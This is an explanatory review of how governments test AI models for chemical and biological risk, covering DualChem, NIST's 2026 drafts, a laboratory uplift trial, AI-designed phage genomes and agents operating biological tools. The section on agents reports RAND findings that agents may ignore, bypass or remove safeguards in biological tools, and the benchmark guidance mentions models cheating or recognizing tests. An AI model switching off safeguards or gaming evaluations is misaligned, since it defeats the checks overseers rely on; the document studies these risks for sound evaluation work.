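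The center is unlikely to recruit chemists every time a company releases a model, so DualChem will probably run without human participants. A model's score then indicates roughly how well a person would do by copying its answers. Scale's participants scored about as well with a model as the average model did alone, which is what copying from an average model would produce. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, a study of biology questions that Scale ran with outside researchers, found that models alone often outscored the novices who used them, so people may get less out of a model than its score suggests.

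The model's score doesn't measure how many answers the person would have found without it. Two models that both score 60% could help that person by very different amounts if one is right about things in every textbook and the other about things that are hard to look up. DualChem would need question-by-question scores for people with only the internet to tell those models apart.

Good answers may also fail to produce good laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports Active Site's trial with beginners, in which 5.2% of those with a model finished all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given wrong advice. This finding supports Scale's decision to measure accuracy, although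 an experiment needs more than accurate answers.

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking what any evaluation measured and which claims that supports. DualChem measured answers to chemistry questions. It supports the claim that current models help chemistry graduates answer such questions, but it is weak evidence about whether anyone could make a chemical weapon.

### Why the government chose chemistry

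Scale AI asked the government which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry, according to Fenkell. When Scale announced the agreement in 2025, it mentioned mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects, none of which is specific to weapons.

Neither Fenkell nor Sehwag gives the government's reasons. Sehwag argues that chemistry is one of the clearest places to study dual-use risk, because advice that helps a student fix an experiment can also make misuse easier. That is a good reason to use chemistry to study how models handle ambiguity, but it doesn't mean that chemistry is where the worst harm could occur.

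The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had repeatedly asked the US center to put pandemics first, and DualChem does little for that goal. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for treating chemical risks separately from biological ones. According to the essay, a pathogen can multiply and spread by itself, while the harm from most chemicals depends on how much someone makes and releases. The two fields also require different knowledge. A model's DualChem score is therefore a poor substitute for a biological test, and the US center has published no biological benchmark of comparable size.

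### The Signature Science agreement

In October 2025, the center also selected Signature Science, a consulting firm owned by the nonprofit Southwest Research Institute, to develop benchmarks that measure what frontier models can do in chemistry and biology and how safe they are. Signature Science (2025) describes the arrangement as a basic ordering agreement, under which the center can issue task orders for specific work, up to a total of $3 million.

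That total equals nearly a third of the center's annual budget, but it is a ceiling, so the center may have spent much less. The scope is wider than DualChem's because it includes testing specialized chemical and biological models before release. The firm also offers red-teaming and laboratory uplift studies.

The firm's announcement describes planned work but doesn't specify a benchmark, task order or deadline, and no benchmark from the agreement appears to be public. The firm may have produced tests anyway, since it would be natural to keep sensitive biological tests private, but the public can't tell whether the center has ordered any.

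### Should contractors build the government's tests?

Scale has a cooperative research and development agreement with the center. By law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and expertise to such an agreement, but it can't pay its partner. The center pays Signature Science for each order. Both agreements give the center skills it would struggle to hire for.

The argument for this is mainly about speed and money. In 2025, Scale argued that building a government testing operation from scratch would be slow and costly, and that it probably couldn't keep up with demand. Britain is a partial counterexample. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the institute has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023. But UK AISI has a far larger budget than the US center, so Scale's argument is stronger for the US than for Britain.

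Scale also presents outside evaluators as a way to make the government less dependent on AI companies. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) criticizes developers' control over what gets tested and what the government finds out. It proposes that outside evaluators build and run the tests, while agencies choose the subjects and interpret the results. However, the testing scheme that Scale announced with US AISI in 2025 left developers with much of the control Scale now criticizes, because they could decide whether to share their results with the government.

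These evaluators also work for the developers, which is the more serious concern. In the same essay, Scale writes that it has worked with the leading model builders since 2023. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* describes supplying training data as the company's main business. In June 2025, four months after the agreement, Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale and hired its chief executive. Meta develops frontier models, so it had an interest in the results of tests like DualChem.

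Such ties could do harm even if no one acts dishonestly. A company might hesitate to publish a damaging result about a large customer. It might also sell developers chemistry data resembling its private test questions, perhaps written by the same experts, which would raise scores without making the models better at chemistry in general. There is no public evidence that Scale has done either. Its main findings on DualChem are unflattering to developers, which counts somewhat in its favor, although publishing bad news about safeguards can also help it sell evaluations. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could easily build more benchmarks in any field the government cares about.

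Signature Science has a smaller conflict of this kind. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) recalls that the work there was for the US government. But the firm also offers red-teaming with developers, and it helped create virology tasks that Anthropic used to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview, according to *SecureBio*, a web page about Anthropic's evaluation partners. If the firm writes similar tasks for the center, the government's tests could have the same blind spots as the developer's own.

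The center should not exclude every firm with developer clients, because those firms have much of the relevant experience. It could instead require its partners to disclose those clients. It could also keep its own copy of the questions and have government staff rerun the test on a few models. Rerunning 600 questions costs far less than writing them, and it would show whether the scores depend on who runs the test.

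## NIST's 2026 drafts on benchmarks and uplift studies

Government testers have mostly chosen their own questions, graders and comparison groups, so readers can rarely compare their results. In 2026 the US center began writing down common methods. It published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, in January, and a statistical companion, AI 800-3, in February. SP 2400-801, a draft on uplift studies, followed in November.

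### AI 800-2 and the international version

CAISI released AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. The draft covers benchmarks that a computer can run and score. These benchmarks suit organizations short of time, money or experts. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists three stages of evaluation: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results.

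In July 2026 an international network of AI institutes published a best-practice document that builds on the draft. The network began in November 2024 and has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside testers who use existing benchmarks. It covers the first two stages in more detail:

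1. Say why the test is needed and define what it measures. "The ability to answer graduate-level science questions" is specific enough to test.
2. Choose a benchmark that measures this. Testers should read some of the questions, check that the best models don't already get nearly everything right, and consider whether models saw the answers in training.
3. Design the procedure. Every model's answers need the same grading. The prompts can differ if the aim is to find out the best each model can do.
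4. Adjust the prompts and settings on one set of questions, then report the score on another.
5. Start with small runs, keep full records, and note whether the model's safeguards were on.
6. Look for faults. The model may have cheated, refused to answer or recognized the test, or the company hosting it may have served a weakened version.

The fourth step guards against adjusting prompts on the same questions used to score the model, which the network calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. If testers keep rewording a prompt until the model does well on 100 questions, its score on those 100 will be too high. US AISI arguably made a similar mistake in its test of o1, because staff made corrections after a full run and then ran the same questions again. However, fixing software faults is less likely to inflate a score than rewording prompts.

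This advice is hard to follow with a small benchmark. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score. LAB-Bench has 33 cloning questions, so 7 to 10 would be set aside. Even with 10 questions, the 95% margin of error could be as large as 31 percentage points.

The network also wants testers to compare automated grades with human ones on a representative sample. Automated grades can be too high. On UK AISI's long-form tasks, which the network cites for their grading rubrics, experts lowered most of the passing grades they checked.

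The network suggests keeping questions or answers private to keep models from learning the answers in advance. NIST took a similar approach in its AI Technology Evaluation program, which grades models on data that only NIST holds, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. The program will start with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

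The ten members' international agreement on how to run benchmarks is useful but narrow. It leaves out red-teaming, refusal tests, expert assessment and uplift studies. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, including what a high biology score means for weapons risk. CAISI's main biological test of GLM-5.2 falls outside the agreement because it measured whether the model would answer sensitive questions.

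### Two kinds of accuracy in AI 800-3

A model that answers 70 out of 100 biology questions correctly scores 70%. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes two things this score can measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on those particular 100 questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the much larger set of similar questions that could have been written for the benchmark.

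The two have different margins of error. Suppose testers ask two hypothetical models the same 100 questions, ten times each:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of answers | Always right on 70 questions, always wrong on 30 | Right 7 times out of 10 on every question |
| Benchmark accuracy | 70%, with no margin of error | 70%, plus or minus 3 points |
| Generalized accuracy | 70%, plus or minus 9 points | 70%, plus or minus 3 points |

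Model A always gives the same answer to a given question, so its score on these 100 questions is certain, but a different 100 might have included more of the kind it gets wrong. Every question is equally hard for Model B, so the choice of questions doesn't matter, and the only uncertainty in its score comes from its inconsistent answers.

The general formulas are:

variance of benchmark accuracy = W / (n x k)

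variance of generalized accuracy = B / n + W / (n x k)

Here n is the number of questions and k is the number of times the model answers each one. B measures how much the model's success rate differs between questions, and W measures how inconsistent it is on the same question. The margin of error is about twice the square root of the variance. Asking each question more often reduces only the part of the variance that contains W. For model A, the only way to improve the estimate of generalized accuracy is to write more questions, which is expensive in biology because experts have to write them.

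The distinction can also change which model looks better. Suppose model C is as consistent as A and always gets 75 of the 100 questions right, including 15 that A misses, but misses 10 that A gets right. C is certainly better on this benchmark, but on similar questions the difference could be anywhere from 5 points in A's favor to 15 points in C's.

According to NIST, the method that US AISI used for its error bars on Claude and o1 is valid for generalized accuracy but gives margins that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. The 2024 error bars therefore suit readers who want to know how the models perform on laboratory questions in general, but they don't apply to tasks that differ from those questions.

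NIST also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model together. In a trial on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, this method gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the AI models than biology or physics questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the AI models, so biosecurity testers can't assume that a question that is hard for an expert is also hard for an AI model.

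Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used a related method at RAND. They found that many of the tasks are no longer informative about the best models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks. An average score can hide these gains. If a benchmark has 80 easy questions that every model gets right and 20 hard ones, a new model that answers 15 of the hard ones instead of 5 raises the total from 85% to 95%, even though the score on the hard questions has tripled.

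Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents. A business may have no use for an agent that fails half the time, but someone who wants to misuse it can keep trying if they can recognize a good answer.

### SP 2400-801, the draft on uplift

When CAISI released AI 800-2, it said it expected to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation. On 24 November 2026 the center, by then called CAISSI, published the first public draft of NIST SP 2400-801, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, in which "SI" means AI. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

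Uplift studies need separate guidance because they involve choices that don't arise when a computer scores a model's answers. Researchers have to decide who takes part, what the comparison group may use, what counts as success and how to express the difference between the groups. Appendix D of AI 800-1 has some advice on the first three. The laboratory trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in 2025 and published in February 2026 shows how much each choice can affect the result.

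### The laboratory trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports on 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices, including the AI summaries in search engines.

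The five tasks modeled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus that scientists use to deliver genes, and measure RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus were the core tasks. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. Staff who checked the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

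| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

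AI made no significant difference to the preregistered main outcome, which was finishing all three core tasks. The other results suggest a modest benefit. People in the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers chose the pooled estimate of 1.42 after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome. The P values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit. A two-sided test would have made the results for growing cells look less convincing.

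Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group became less convinced during the study that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, though UK AISI reported the opposite pattern in its own laboratory studies.

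### Three ways to express uplift

The result for growing cells can be expressed in three ways:

- The difference in success rates is 68.8% - 55.3% = 13.5 percentage points.
- The ratio of success rates is 68.8 / 55.3, or about 1.25.
- The odds ratio is (53/24) / (42/34), or about 1.8.

All three are correct, but "1.8 times the odds" sounds much more impressive than "25% more likely to succeed". The choice of measure matters even more when few people succeed. For the core tasks, the 95% interval for the ratio includes a success rate 2.6 times as high with AI, but the interval for the difference, which runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better, seems to rule out a large effect.

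Whether the difference or the ratio matters more depends on the threat. If a government is worried about one particular person, the difference is the extra chance that this person succeeds. If it is worried about many people who might try, going from 5 successes per 1,000 to 10 adds only half a percentage point but doubles the number who succeed. Studies should therefore report the success rate in each group, which UK AISI's study of protocol writing did not do, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

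These measures are also easy to mislabel. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* reports that beginners with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks, but the interval it gives, from 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. That is still a far larger effect than the laboratory trial found.

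### What the null result shows

The trial does not rule out an effect from AI. When planning it, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. Raising that chance to 80% at such a low success rate would have required more than 300 people in each group.

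The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. If the models had made beginners as capable as trained scientists, many more than four people would have finished. In that sense, the result was reassuring about mid-2025 models used by people with four hours of training in how to use them.

The reason many participants failed makes the result less reassuring about newer models. In the DNA assembly task, they first had to choose the right pieces from a list, which requires no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct pieces, but Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The original count had made it look as if most of the 56 failed at the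 manual work, since only 12 completed the task.

This raises the success rate in the lab from 12 out of 56 (21%) to as much as 12 out of 29 (41%). Those 29 may have been more careful than the rest, so correct advice might not have raised everyone's success rate to 41%. But bad advice clearly explains some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore show more uplift.

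The reanalysis also suggests a cheap way to keep an old trial useful. If researchers record exactly where people failed, testers can give a new model only those steps and see whether its advice is better than the old model's. A large improvement would be a good reason to pay for another trial.

The setting also differed from real misuse in ways that push the result in both directions. Participants had a working laboratory and an inventory of materials, which someone acting alone would have to obtain, but they couldn't ask another person for help or study outside the sessions. The Frontier Model Forum, which the large AI developers support, was one of the two funders and had a representative on the advisory board. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance and hid group assignments from the people who analyzed the data, which left little room for a funder to influence the result.

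### From benchmark scores to real-world risk

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, a review posted in late August 2026 by Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, focuses mainly on the gap between exam results and laboratory results. It draws on work on benchmarks, uplift trials, DNA screening and the filtering of training data to examine what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner tried to use AI agents to check the facts in a draft, but nearly every model refused some of the work because of the subject. Those refusals would count in a model's favor on a test like CAISI's.

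*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a shorter paper written in March, compares the laboratory trial with the study of computer-based tasks. It concludes that AI is removing the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. The November reanalysis makes this division less clear, since many people who seemed to have failed at physical work had chosen the wrong materials. The March paper also identifies a scenario that researchers have hardly tested, in which a beginner uses AI to design an experiment and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The beginner's lack of manual skill would then matter much less.

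None of the new guidance is specific to biology. AI 800-2, AI 800-3 and the network's document set out general methods for testing language models, and SP 2400-801 is about uplift from AI in general. Someone running a biological study still has to choose a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one closely enough, and decide how large an effect should cause concern. Appendix D of AI 800-1 has advice on choosing the task but leaves developers to decide how large an effect is concerning.

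## How far government testing reaches specialized biological models

Neither the US nor the UK institute appears to have published a test of another developer's model that designs DNA or proteins. The closest is UK AISI's October 2026 study of protein models, which its researchers helped train so they could test a safeguard. Several US documents cover specialized models, but none explains how to test one.

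### What each instrument covers

| Instrument | Are specialized models in its formal scope? | Actual use for these models |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Yes, above 10^23 training operations | A duty to report but not to test, gone since January 2025 |
| Request for information (2024) | Yes, all chem-bio AI models | Responses, but no published guidance or results |
| NSM-25 (2024) | Partly: mainly models that federal agencies release | No public test |
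| Joint US and UK tests (2024) | No | None |
| AI 800-1, second draft (2025) | Only where a general-purpose model operates them or helps a person do so | No tests for the specialized model itself |
| US center's mandate and agreements with developers (since 2025) | Nothing rules them out | Published tests cover only general-purpose models |
| Signature Science agreement (2025) | Yes, including tests before release | No public benchmark or result |
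| UK AISI's research (2026) | Yes | Experiments on its own protein models and on copies of existing tools |
| DualChem (2026) | No | None |
| NIST's drafts on benchmarks and uplift (2026) | Language models, and uplift from AI in general | No method for a model that produces sequences |
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 (2026) | No, only hacking | None |

The order, the request for information and the Signature Science agreement all explicitly cover specialized models, but none has led to a public test of such a model. The US center may be doing more in private, since its chemistry and biology team evaluates the kinds of tasks these models perform.

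Access may be part of the problem. The center's agreements are with five large developers of general-purpose models. Two of them also make models for biology. Google DeepMind has AlphaFold 3, and OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, in April 2026. The center could ask to test both models. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes GPT-Rosalind as OpenAI's first frontier model for a specific field. The center has no public agreement with the Arc Institute, which publishes Evo 2, or with the University of Washington institute that released RFdiffusion3.

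### Why chatbot tests do not carry over

Experts worry about chatbots and specialized biological models for different reasons. At a roundtable described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), several participants stressed that chatbots can bring biological knowledge to more people, while others were more concerned that specialized tools could let skilled people do more. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, makes the same distinction and calls design tools "a different threat surface" from language models.

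Most chatbot benchmarks have an answer key, but a protein design task can have too many workable answers to list in advance. If a laundry company asks a protein model for an enzyme that tolerates hotter water, the model returns a sequence of a few hundred letters, and many other sequences might work just as well. The Congressional Research Service notes that someone has to make and evaluate an AI-generated design to learn whether it has any practical value.

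Many specialized models also never refuse requests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents a benchmark that uses refusals to judge how well AI models balance safety and usefulness in biology. A model that reads a stretch of DNA and continues it has no way to decline, and it can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from a terrorist by the sequence they enter. It would count as fully compliant on a test like the one CAISI gave GLM-5.2, even if its output were useless.

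A company that runs a specialized model on its own servers can turn users away. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, explain that the host can look for suspicious patterns of queries, ask users for more proof of identity or send a case to a human reviewer. Government testers could try to get past these controls, much as they try to jailbreak a chatbot, but they would be testing the service, so the result wouldn't apply to a copy that people run on their own computers.

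Choosing participants is also difficult. Uplift studies of chatbots usually recruit beginners, but a beginner might fail to install RFdiffusion3, and that failure would not show what a protein engineer could do with it. A useful study would need skilled people, who are scarce and expensive. It would also have to look for designs that nobody could make before, because a single such design may not show up in an average success rate.

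Harmless substitutes work fairly well for testing a chatbot's general laboratory skills but are less reliable for testing specialized biological models. A protein model may be excellent with laundry enzymes and poor with viral proteins. UK AISI's researchers produced this pattern on purpose by leaving viral proteins out of the training data. A good score on a harmless enzyme therefore doesn't show that a model is dangerous, and testers need data on viral proteins to measure how well it handles them.

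Some models fall between chatbots and specialized biological models. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe MP4 and Pinal, which generate proteins from requests in plain English. Testers could check whether such a model refuses a dangerous request, as they would with a chatbot, but would still need a laboratory to find out whether its proteins work. GPT-Rosalind, another model in this middle group, answers in words, so many of the existing question sets would suit it.

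### Methods proposed instead

The main proposals are to score predictions on data the model has not seen, check whether leaving out training data limits the model, and have experts rate tools based on what is known about them.

The first method needs no laboratory work if someone has already published the measurements. Testers set some of them aside, ask the model to predict them, and compare the two. Often only the order matters. For example, a laboratory measures five variants of a laundry enzyme and ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for heat tolerance. The model ranks the same variants 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. A rank correlation summarizes how well the two orders agree:

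rank correlation = 1 - 6 x (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n x (n² - 1))

Here n is the number of variants. Four variants are one place off, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 - 24/120 = 0.8. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0 on average.

The score depends heavily on which measurements the testers set aside for testing. A model trained on close relatives of the test proteins may score well even if it can't handle unfamiliar ones. Teran reports that biological foundation models, which are large models adaptable to many tasks, still struggle with cases unlike their training data and particularly with the effects of mutations in viruses. Testers therefore need to report how much the test proteins differ from those in the training data.

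Teran also reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large foundation models on specific tasks. A government that tested only the largest biological models would therefore miss some of the most capable ones, the same weakness the 10^23 threshold had.

Researchers test whether leaving data out of training limits a model by comparing versions trained with and without the data and then trying to undo the restriction, as UK AISI's study did. When other researchers trained Evo 1, the predecessor of Evo 2, on the viral data its developers had withheld, it became significantly better at predicting traits such as virulence, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues.

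A report on a data filter should quantify at least how much ability the model lost and how much it costs to restore. If a filter removes 60% of a model's skill with viral proteins but anyone with the data can restore it for $80, the filter will stop a casual user but not a skilled one, and access to the withheld data would matter more than the filter.

Expert rating is the quickest of the three methods. Specialists read about a tool and judge what it can do, how easily people can get it and how someone might misuse it. They can cover dozens of tools without running experiments. But developers' descriptions of their own tools may be too generous, and the ratings can't show whether a design would work. Expert rating is best for deciding which models to test properly.

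### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

#### The National Academies study

The study that Executive Order 14110 had commissioned appeared in March 2025, two months after the order's revocation. Fuller (2025), in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, announced it for the National Academies. The committee looked at three possible misuses and reached a different conclusion on each:

- Designing toxins and other biological molecules. AI tools could already do this, but the harm would probably stay local, because a toxin doesn't spread from person to person.
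- Making an existing pathogen more harmful. Tools might be able to model some very specific features related to virulence, but they lacked enough data and couldn't capture how the many parts of a pathogen interact.
- Designing a virus from scratch. No available tool could do this, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one.

The committee added that AI tools don't necessarily make it easier to produce a design physically. They help most with ideas and designs.

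The National Academies recommended that the Defense Department and US AISI develop an "if-then" strategy, under which new data or a new capability would trigger a closer look. For example, if researchers found clear links between viral sequences and virulence, the government would check whether AI models could now predict or design virulence. If a model could predictably generate a new virus able to reproduce, the government would assess the risk of weapons development.

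This approach would spare the government from testing every model. Large biological datasets take time to collect, so their appearance gives some warning. The strategy also needs thresholds, which the committee left to the two agencies. Neither appears to have published such a strategy.

#### The risk index

In September 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of AI-enabled biological tools. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the index covered 57 state-of-the-art tools and rated 13 "Red", for high concern, and 15 "Amber", for needing individual follow-up. Several of the red tools could help predict mutations that might let a pandemic pathogen escape immunity.

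The index sorted particular tools by level of concern, whereas the National Academies had described what AI tools in general could do. The index also made government testing look more manageable. If one person could test each tool in two weeks, testing the 13 red ones would take that person six months, compared with more than 40 years for all 1,107 tools in the later worldwide count. The red tools made up 23% of the 57 leading tools, but that percentage may not apply to all tools.

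A red rating is not a laboratory result, and RAND itself describes existing assessments as "mostly static and descriptive". Teran found that large biological models remain weak at predicting the effects of viral mutations, which is a reason to doubt some of the worrying functions, although a purpose-built tool may do better.

According to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, 61.5% of the tools with high misuse potential were fully open source, which matches 8 of the 13 red tools. Testing those eight would mainly inform decisions about their successors.

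RAND is developing an observatory to keep the ratings up to date. It will use a language model to screen descriptions of new tools before experts review them. The public will see summaries, while trusted government users will get the detailed assessments. RAND also plans a calculator for developers to assess their own tools, but says it won't work as a safety certificate.

#### AI-designed virus genomes

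Also in September 2025, researchers led by Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute posted the first complete virus genomes designed by generative AI. The viruses were bacteriophages, or phages, which infect bacteria, not people, animals or plants. *Science* published the work on 6 August 2026. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) describes how the team used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to generate thousands of candidates, then filtered them down to nearly 300. The team built 285 of these genomes, and 16 produced working phages.

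This means the National Academies' conclusion that no tool could design a virus from scratch no longer holds, at least for small phages. It also suggests that existing genome data were good enough to design them, though the committee had known of no suitable dataset. The result doesn't show that either model can design a virus that infects people. Both models' developers had left such viruses out of the training data, and phage genomes are much easier to design than those of many human viruses.

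The success rate was 16 out of 285, or 5.6% (95% confidence interval roughly 3.5% to 8.9%). Whether this counts as "predictably" generating a virus, as in the committee's if-then example, depends on how many designs someone can afford to make. If each design has the same independent chance of working, then:

chance that all n designs fail = (1 - 16/285)^n

The chance that every design fails is about 31% with 20 designs and below 5% with 52. A laboratory that could make 52 designs would very probably get at least one working phage, which seems predictable enough to justify a closer look by the government.

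All 285 designs had passed the team's selection, but 94% of them failed in the laboratory, so a tester who trusted the computer filters would have greatly overestimated the models. A tester who made only 20 designs might have found no working phage and wrongly concluded that the models couldn't design one.

The experiment also proved that designs from a general DNA model can work as whole viruses, which the risk index had not shown. It doesn't validate the index's ratings, because the team wasn't testing the functions that had put particular tools in the red group. But it shows why a one-off index goes out of date quickly.

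The work could also eventually help doctors treat infections that no longer respond to antibiotics. Some of the designed phages killed bacteria better than phiX174, the natural phage the team compared them with. A mixture of the designed phages also worked against bacteria that had become resistant to phiX174.

### Agents that operate biological tools

AI agents connect the two kinds of model. A person who can't run a protein design program may be able to ask an agent to choose one, prepare the files, run it and explain the output. GPT-Rosalind, for instance, comes with a plugin that connects OpenAI's coding agent to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources.

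The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (31 July 2026) argues that testing an agent and a tool separately can miss what they can do together. The agent could make the tool available to less skilled people, or help experts combine several tools in ways that would otherwise be impractical. The forum cites a June 2026 RAND evaluation that found agents could already select and operate several biological tools at a basic level.

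The brief recommends that joint tests cover choosing tools, operating them and completing long tasks with many steps. It also recommends checking whether an agent can rebuild a private tool from published papers or restore an ability that developers filtered out. UK AISI and SecureBio's October study tested coding agents on the first of these two tasks.

Safeguards inside biological tools may not be enough. According to the Frontier Model Forum, RAND's experiments in July 2026 suggest that agents may ignore, bypass or switch off these restrictions. For example, an agent with permission to edit a tool's code might remove a warning or block that the developer added. The forum therefore wants controls on the agent, the tool and the systems that connect them. Monitoring also has to cover the whole project, because individual requests may not look suspicious.

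Testing an AI agent that uses a biological tool only partly tests the tool. In a hypothetical test, an agent tries 100 times to redesign a laundry enzyme to work in hotter water. It succeeds 5 times without a protein design tool and 30 times with one. An experienced protein engineer using the same tool succeeds 60 times in 100 tries. The agent's 30 successes are a reasonable measure of what a beginner could achieve by relying on the agent, but they understate what the tool can do for an expert. Some of the agent's failures may come from a badly prepared file, a mistake that a better agent released a month later would avoid.

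The result would also go out of date if a better design tool became available. Someone would then have to rerun the test, but the agent's developer might see no reason to request a new evaluation because the agent itself had not changed.

Testing only the tool, by contrast, can miss the uplift it gives beginners who use it through an agent. If beginners can't operate the tool alone, a study of them would show no uplift, even though the same beginners might succeed 30 times out of 100 with an agent. Governments need both tests for the few tools that cause the most concern, and only the agent test for ordinary ones.

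Government testing has come closest to specialized models in its work on agents. AI 800-1 recommends that developers test whether a general-purpose model can operate biological tools, and UK AISI gave agents biology software for its plasmid tests. Neither institute appears to have published scores for an agent using an existing AI model to design proteins or genomes.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that some frontier developers are well placed to do this testing. They have the agents, records of how customers use them, and the computing power. But a developer has less reason to look for dangers in a university's design tool than in its own product. Developers of specialized models can't test agents that their users choose later. A government body could test combinations that no single developer is responsible for.

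Laboratory automation may eventually make these tests more urgent. GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in a project with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. But experts told Teran that most automated laboratories can handle only particular workflows and are less flexible than a human researcher. Turning a design into a physical result remains a significant constraint.

### The case for government testing

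The strongest practical argument for government testing of specialized biological models is that hardly anyone else tests them. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 3% of biological foundation models and design tools have safeguards. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report that researchers at Johns Hopkins, Stanford, Oxford and other universities have warned that developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments. The researchers argue that other life sciences wouldn't tolerate this.

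The case for testing before release is stronger for open models, because developers can't recall published weights after a bad test result. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore want developers of frontier biological design tools to document a risk assessment before publishing weights, under mandatory federal standards. They also want Congress to let a federal body, possibly CAISI, regulate models that fall below general compute thresholds but have strong biological abilities or were trained on biological data.

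Their proposal gives better guidance on which models to test than on how to test them. It lists four abilities for evaluators to check. Two of them, writing usable laboratory protocols and helping nonexperts with practical know-how, are chatbot abilities, so a model that produces only DNA sequences would pass both checks automatically. The other two, enhancing pathogens and evading existing controls, apply to design models, but the report doesn't explain how to measure them safely.

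The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wants governance to start with a narrow set of harms and to cover, at a minimum, AI that could substantially help someone create new pathogens capable of starting a pandemic in people, animals or plants. It also wants to protect the benefits of AI for medicine and public health. Its director, Tom Inglesby, told Axios that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks.

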